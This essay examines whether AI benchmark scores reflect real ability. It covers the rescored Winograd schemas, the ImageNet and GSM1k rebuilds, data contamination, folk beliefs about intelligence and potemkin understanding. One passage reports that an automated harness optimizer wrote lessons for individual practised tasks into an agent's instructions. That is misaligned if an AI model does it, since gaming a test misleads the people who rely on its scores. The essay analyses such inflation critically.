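In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 published sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would look for "clever tricks that will allow computers to solve this very narrow type" of problem. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had guessed that a smart graduate student could do it. Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the first system to do much better than chance.

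Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, who helped write the 2022 history, now agree with Hofstadter that solving Winograd schemas is not a sign of common sense in general. Two of them designed the test and changed their minds after machines passed it, so their judgment needs support from evidence about how the machines passed.

### Both twins or neither

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such evidence in *Back to Square One*. They retrained one of the successful systems, a language model called RoBERTa that had been trained on WinoGrande, a set of about 41,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. They gave it credit only if it got both twins right. They also deleted the two nouns from each sentence and had the model choose between them anyway. A person given the resulting fragment, such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", could only guess between the trophy and the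 suitcase.

| Test | Single sentences | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Original schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original schemas, nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |

The first two scores on the original schemas correspond to 28 wrong answers out of 272 sentences and 28 failed pairs out of 136, so no pair contains two mistakes. In every failed pair, the model must have chosen the same noun both times, as though the changed word made no difference. It still got 108 pairs right, far more than guessing would produce.

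The scores with the nouns deleted show that some of those successes did not require understanding the sentence. Some schemas contain associations that their designers missed. The model also got the trophy pair right without its nouns, and Elazar and colleagues suspect it had memorized this much-quoted example from the web.

Elazar and colleagues then tested six models that had not been trained on WinoGrande. All six did worse than guessing on WinoGrande pairs, and they concluded that training on the task had produced most of the apparent progress. Two of the models did better on the original Winograd schemas, answering both sentences correctly in 58% and 48% of pairs. Removing the sentences that people had flagged as too easy lowered these scores to 55% and 42%. Elazar and colleagues trust WinoGrande more because it contains fewer accidental clues, but they admit that its sentences can be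 unnatural, which may also have lowered the scores of models not trained on it.

Elazar and colleagues mostly rescored existing sentences more strictly instead of writing a new test. Writing new schemas is slow, because both sentences in a pair have to sound natural while differing by only a word or two. Davis could produce about three schemas an hour. In 2015 he wrote 60 for the contest but never published them, and they would have made a good fresh test for the models of 2019.

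### New photographs for ImageNet

Image recognition offers a full rebuild. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years, often adjusting a model and testing it again on the same images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test set in three steps:

1. They collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had done, and kept to roughly the same upload dates.
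2. They showed paid workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that belonged to a given category, such as goldfish. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency.
3. They chose ten images for each category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images, which gave them 10,000 in total.

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, one of the oldest models, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place, while the leader fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third. A simple formula predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

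new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the old images should therefore score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1. If researchers had spent those years fitting their models to the particular images in the old test, later models' leads should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the progress was real and that the new images were probably a little harder.

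### Why a new test may be harder

They supported this explanation by choosing images from the same candidates in two other ways. All the images in the three sets had correct labels.

| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change from the old accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
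| The ten highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first and last rows cover the same models, but a reader might conclude from the first row alone that the models had been fitted to the old test, and from the last row alone that they had not.

The matched set was much harder than the original images, even though its average selection frequency was no lower than their 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that an image's selection frequency can only be estimated. Suppose 60% of all people would select a certain blurry goldfish. If ten workers see it, there is about a one-in-six chance that at least eight will select it. If eight do, the researchers would match it with an original image whose true frequency is 80%. Raw search results contain many more doubtful images than a finished collection does, so the new set will contain more images whose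 measured frequency is too high. The new test can therefore be harder even though the measured frequencies match.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking would also have held if years of adjustment had raised every model's old score by the same amount. Similarly, Castillo's pelican experiment could not have detected training that helped all seven labs equally.

### A thousand new school problems

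In 2024 the data company Scale AI rebuilt GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, as GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new version's 1,205 problems, which people wrote without help from language models. The writers matched the number of solution steps in GSM8K, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.

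The researchers also checked whether the new test was harder. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems or 4.36 of the new ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones and were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two language models whose training data was older than GSM8K, and so could not have included its questions, scored about the same on both tests.

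The drops varied by model, whereas on ImageNet every model's score had fallen. Some models lost up to 8 percentage points, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. The new problems were no harder for people, and many models did no worse on them, so preparation is a much better explanation for the drops here than it was for ImageNet.

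Even the models whose scores fell could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new test, so its old score had overstated its ability. But it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the text of the old problems word for word, which is a sign that it was trained on them. Scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to do so, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models whose scores fell most showed little sign of having been trained on the problems. Llemma's developers published their training data and found a few of the problems in it, yet the Llemma models' scores hardly fell.

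The researchers suggest two other explanations. Developers may have trained on problems that closely resembled the old ones, or they may have saved several versions of a model and released the one with the best benchmark score. Selecting this way favours versions that scored well by chance, as with Meta's variants on Chatbot Arena.

It is also unclear why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have been better at keeping test questions out of the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not fall. The company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

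### Equal for people, unequal for models

Checking the difficulty on people is sensible, but two questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues demonstrated this with a family puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026). Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

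The researchers changed only the two numbers, kept them at seven or below, and asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. It had no such trouble with simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are, so it could evidently read the numbers and add one. OpenAI's o3-mini and other reasoning models from around the start of 2025 did better overall, but their accuracy still varied considerably between versions.

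A critic who had published the version that GPT-4 got right and then tested GPT-4 on the other would have seen its score drop by nearly 100 points, even if no one had patched the model. Such quirks mostly average out in a test the size of GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems, but a rebuilt test with only a dozen or two items is too small to rely on that.

### Three newer rebuilds

Most of the models in these studies are now several years old. A more recent test, IFBench (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), measures whether models follow exact instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that models trained on a small set of such instructions learned to follow those but did poorly on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar instructions were of different kinds, so the drop measures how narrow the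 training was, not just whether the models had memorized test items.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in programs that automatically improve an agent's harness. They let three such optimizers adjust separate copies of an agent based on GPT-5.5, using 12 difficult computing tasks. They then tested every copy on 10 more tasks from the same benchmark. Each agent tried each task twice. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of successful attempts.

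| Agent | 12 practised tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimized | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 |

GEPA's copy did better than the original agent on the practised tasks and worse on the new ones, but the gaps were only two and three attempts, so chance could easily have produced both. The instructions GEPA wrote are better evidence of item patching, because they grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for individual tasks by name. The other two optimizers made more general changes, such as handling faulty commands better, and both of their agents improved on the new tasks.

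The researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and they describe it as the best of the three at carrying its gains over to new tasks. RELAI-VCL has the highest score on all 22 tasks combined, but Meta Harness had one more successful attempt on the ten new tasks.

The largest recent drop is in computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have learned about the older vulnerabilities in training, the company also built a version with only vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

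The figures are correct, but they do not show that 61 points of the old score came from memory. The new version contains 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns that some of them may be impossible to exploit in the required way, so the highest possible score is unknown. The company did not report checking whether the two versions are equally difficult, for example by giving both to human experts.

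GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI attributes part of this drop to a limit on the number of steps, and Sol reached 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Astra kept its lead, which became much larger relative to Sol's score. This resembles the ImageNet results more than the GSM1k results, although two models are far too few to establish a pattern. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it cannot have memorized.

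### Giving every model the same practice

Like other sibling tests, a rebuilt test cannot detect domain training. A model trained on a million school maths problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, just as training on similar puzzles can help with ARC's private sets.

Elazar and colleagues tried to remove the effect of practice by testing models that had no practice. But a model tested this way may fail because the format is unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt instead gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing it.

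Suppose an older model scores 45% on a multiple-choice test and a newer one, built with the same amount of computing, scores 60%. Both then train on the same large set of multiple-choice questions. If they now score 61% and 62%, the newer model's lead came almost entirely from practice that the older one had missed. If they score 50% and 65%, the newer model has some other advantage. Results on the knowledge test MMLU resembled the first case.

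Newer models may still be better, because the comparison is between models built with equal amounts of computing, and developers have kept using more. But a company can appear to have found a more efficient way to build models when it has only started practising for the test earlier than its competitors. A rebuilt version of MMLU would probably not have revealed this, because practice with multiple-choice questions also helps with new ones.

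### Scores that rise together

In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, a single capability score accounted for most of the differences between chat models, so a model that was good at school mathematics was usually also good at answering questions about history or law. If practice for particular tests were the main reason for high scores, a model that did well on one test should more often do badly on an unrelated one that its developer had neglected.

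OpenAI's launch figures for Astra look similar. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all 33 capability measures for which OpenAI gives both scores, including tests of programming, medicine and reading sheet music. Its leads range from less than half a point to more than 90 points, though the change of settings inflates the largest, on ARC-AGI-3.

These figures are weaker evidence against test preparation than they seem. A developer that trains for one popular benchmark probably trains for the others too, which would also make the scores rise together. OpenAI also chose which tests to publish and created several of them itself. The ImageNet rebuild is more convincing evidence because the new images did not exist as a test when researchers built the models.

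Still, preparation for particular test questions can explain only a small part of the gap between weak and strong models. It seems to have added at most about 8 points on GSM8K, and little or nothing for the best models, while the scores of weak and strong models differ by many times that. The comparison with GSM1k doesn't limit how much domain training could have added, because such training would have raised scores on both versions. A few points matter much more when two models are close. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but lost to it by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. General ability cannot explain both results, and neither score shows how much each company had practised.

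## What evaluators assume about intelligence

A rebuilt test can show whether a score holds up on new questions of the same kind, but not what the score implies about other tasks, which are usually what a sceptic cares about. People fill this gap with a folk theory of intelligence, an unexamined belief about which behaviours show intelligence and which other abilities follow from them. Sternberg (2012) writes in *The Concept of intelligence* that everybody has some conception of intelligence, but "no one knows for certain what it actually is".

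Four such beliefs made many of the tests from ELIZA to "strawberry" persuasive:

- Fluent talk shows understanding.
- What is easy for people is easy for any intelligent system.
- One absurd mistake refutes competence elsewhere.
- Anything that passes a human exam has the skills of a person who passes it.

All four work fairly well for judging people.

### What people count as signs of intelligence

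In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1980; journal version with colleagues, 1981) reported three experiments on how laypeople and experts think about intelligence. The researchers first asked people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence. Laypeople's conceptions had three main parts: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Experts' conceptions were similar but gave less weight to social competence. These conceptions vary between cultures. According to *On Human Intelligence*, a later study in Taiwan found a different set, including intellectual self-assertion and self-effacement.

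The participants were describing people, not machines. But even before it has solved any problem, a chatbot that converses well and politely shows two of the three things laypeople look for.

Inferring a person's other abilities from one good performance has some scientific support. Charles Spearman, an early psychologist of intelligence, proposed that a single general factor, *g*, underlies the different abilities that intelligence tests measure. LibreTexts' *Defining and Measuring Intelligence* reports that virtually all psychologists now accept some such factor. According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the inference does not apply to machines.

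Brooks's rule is a little too strong for language models, because a single capability score accounted for most of the differences between the chat models that Ren and colleagues compared. A model that outperforms others on one benchmark will probably outperform them on other benchmarks. But its ranking doesn't show which tasks it can do. To infer that from one success or failure, an evaluator also has to assume that the same tasks are hard for machines and people.

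### Fluent talk

People learn to talk about boats by using them, or from others who have used them. Nobody can memorize enough sentences to bluff about every subject, so a person who talks sensibly about many subjects for an hour almost certainly knows something about them.

ELIZA avoided the need for knowledge by playing a therapist. Language models have to learn a great deal to talk well, but they learn from far more text than anyone could read. They may learn how people explain a concept without learning to apply it. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, and when asked about its choice, it recognized the mistake. Someone who heard only the explanation would have had no reason to expect that mistake.

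### Easy for people, easy for machines

A person who can do calculus can almost always add, because schools teach addition first and calculus depends on it. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect the same order of difficulty from a machine. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many people got each one wrong. People answered 67% correctly on average, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly. But ChatGPT was about as likely to fail a problem that people found easy as one they found hard.

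Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on particular problems. They expected both to do worse on problems that people find hard. The effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT, so participants made some allowance for its being a machine, but the effect should have been close to zero.

In a further experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to a person or an AI and learned after each one whether the answer was right. People succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up choosing the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% found the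 policy and 15% ended up choosing the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a human manner encourages people to expect human strengths and weaknesses.

### One absurd mistake

A silly mistake is strong evidence of incompetence in a person because competent people rarely make one. Suppose a competent bookkeeper gets a simple sum wrong 1% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. If an employer thinks a new bookkeeper is equally likely to be either, one wrong sum raises the chance of incompetence from 50% to 98%. Now suppose that a capable language model miscounts the letters in a word 40% of the time and a poor model 50% of the time. One miscount raises the chance that the model is a poor one only from 50% to 56%. The miscount looks just as silly as the wrong sum, but it is weak evidence of a poor model because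 capable models often make the same mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people react to a machine's silly mistakes much as they would to a person's. In a field experiment, they showed about 900 current or expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy gets no help from advice on where to install the seat or from advice on baby food, but the baby food advice seems much more stupid.

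Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, Dewey, instead of some articles. Only 39% of those who saw the less reasonable mistakes did, although most of Dewey's answers are highly useful.

A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when on hard ones, a difference that chance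 could explain.

These participants saw all ten attempts and a summary of the results, so they knew how often the tool failed. Someone who sees a screenshot of ChatGPT miscounting the letters in "cranberry" doesn't know how often it makes such mistakes, and may have to judge it by how silly this one looks.

### Why people can trust a better model too much

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people conclude about a language model from a single answer. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

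For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when it would. According to its predictions, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's expectations, compared with 32% for a right answer. For instance, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to change expectations about a difficult chemistry question, while a right answer was not.

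Such generalizations can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user sees that A is limited, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers. B seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user was better off with A.

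Real models fail in similarly unexpected places. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football problem, then failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to score eight models. A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. For a user willing to rely on a model when it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, the score gives far more weight to wrong answers. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

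The reversal is small. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong, which was a little over 60% for both models and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. The score also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes, so GPT-4's users might still have seen fewer of them. The study shows that people are slightly worse at guessing where GPT-4 will fail, which matters most when they don't check its answers.

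### Passing a human exam

A good exam has a few questions that expose every misunderstanding people actually have of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. A language model may misunderstand the concept in other ways, so it could answer the keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Winograd also mentioned when he talked about SHRDLU.

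An exam can predict how a model will do on similar exams. If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, it should get about 95% of another random sample right. There is more reason to doubt that its score predicts how well it would do the work that the exam qualifies people to do.

The potemkin rate is how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly, doubled for yes-or-no questions so that random guessing scores 1. It averaged 0.55 for sorting examples and 0.40 for producing or editing them, but models differed a good deal. When asked to produce examples, Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

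When the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with passing, its answers to further questions improved only modestly.

They then checked whether the models were at least consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

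A broader test started from benchmark questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and graded answers to them. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which was again doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62. The researchers call this rate a lower bound because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. Even o3-mini had a rate of 0.66.

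Not all of these mistakes are clearly misunderstandings. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. A person who knows what a third cousin is could make the same slip. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. Their results are strong evidence that a correct definition is a poor guide to how well these models could use a concept, but weaker evidence about how much the models' mistakes differ from people's.

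### Knowing more than one can show

Psychologists usually distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding by separating competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the right form but misspoke.

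Researchers who study infants and animals try to remove obstacles that might hide what their subjects know. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but this may only be poor motor control. Babies also stare longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests they do expect things to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a real difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

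Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair" in the same way. He writes mainly about image recognition, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. Healy's test with the letters of "blueberry" separated was fair in this sense because it removed the obstacle of tokenization, but ChatGPT still failed it.

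The *ARC-AGI-3* games had the opposite result. OpenAI had reason to suspect an obstacle when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, because the model had already beaten much longer games, including *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training data ended. Once it could keep its earlier reasoning, Sol finished all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Much of its low score had been a failure of performance rather than a lack of ability.

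The distinction is easy to abuse because a model's defenders can blame any failure on some obstacle. They should have to name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds once it is removed. Any help they give the model must not supply the missing ability, as a harness that contains strategies for the games would.

A comparison can also be unfair because the evaluator scores other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human ability, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Readers could make this mistake if they take the statement that people can solve 100% of the *ARC-AGI-3* games to describe a typical person.

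### Letters and theorems

In 2026 AI systems were still miscounting letters while solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. On May 20, three weeks after users caught ChatGPT miscounting letters in "cranberry", OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Two weeks later, Yank-Jacobs (2026) reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overviews counted p's in the word "Google" and that ChatGPT had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week.

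In July GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim from the 1970s about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. The proof shows that every graph has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would cut one part of the graph off from another. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, eight loops are always enough.

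The models that miscounted letters were not always the ones that did the mathematics. GPT-5.2 comes closest to having done both. *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, December 2025) reported that the model made the same mistake with "raspberry". OpenAI later described a collaboration with physicists in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula in particle physics, another OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists verified it. Even here the conditions probably differed, because a chatbot may spend a second on a spelling question while researchers let a model work for hours. Sol's instructions for the conjecture allowed up to 64 agents and called for at least eight hours of work before it considered giving up.

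Still, anyone who concluded from the letter-counting questions that these systems could not reason would have badly underestimated them. The questions were better evidence about reliability, since a system's ability to write proofs about graphs doesn't help a user who needs letters counted.

It is also unsafe to infer that a model can do arithmetic because it can do advanced mathematics. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, hoped this would convince doubters that AI is "no longer bad at arithmetic and math". It should convince them about mathematics, but a model can prove a theorem and still get a sum wrong. A problem's reputation for difficulty can also mislead. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific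 American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard. Some famous problems may therefore have fairly easy solutions that nobody has found.

### Moving the goalposts

When a machine passes a test and critics ask for a harder one, people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Alexander made this complaint about Marcus and GPT-3. If critics reject every test as soon as a machine passes it, no result could count against them. Critics can reply that nobody knows how good a test is until something passes it, and that a pass sometimes exposes a shortcut its designers missed.

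The reply is convincing when there is evidence of a shortcut besides the pass itself. For example, a model could still answer some of the Winograd schemas after researchers deleted the nouns. The reply is also more convincing if a critic objected beforehand. Hofstadter warned that programs might solve the schemas by tricks eight years before any program did well on them, and ARC Prize said when it released its games that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

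Predictions about AI in mathematics have quickly become outdated. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed three months later. One proof does not show that models can do everything mathematicians do, but a critic who still holds this view now needs to say which abilities they lack.

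De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, respond by redefining proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, 17 million lines of computer-checked code that nobody has read through are not a proof. Introducing a new definition after the result looks like moving the goalposts, and the hypothesis is still true and a computer has still checked every step. But the wish for understanding is older than the result. McBurnett notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that summer for putting less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on explaining proofs.

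A flawed test can mislead both critics and enthusiasts. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the stored solutions from memory, so their scores may have been too high. It also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, including tests that rejected correct programs, so the benchmark caused some of the apparent failures.

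Landgrebe and Smith believe that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but they accept that bad benchmarks do not prove it, because a test that overstates an ability does not show that the ability is absent. They also predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture already counts against this prediction, since nobody had written one for a model to learn from.
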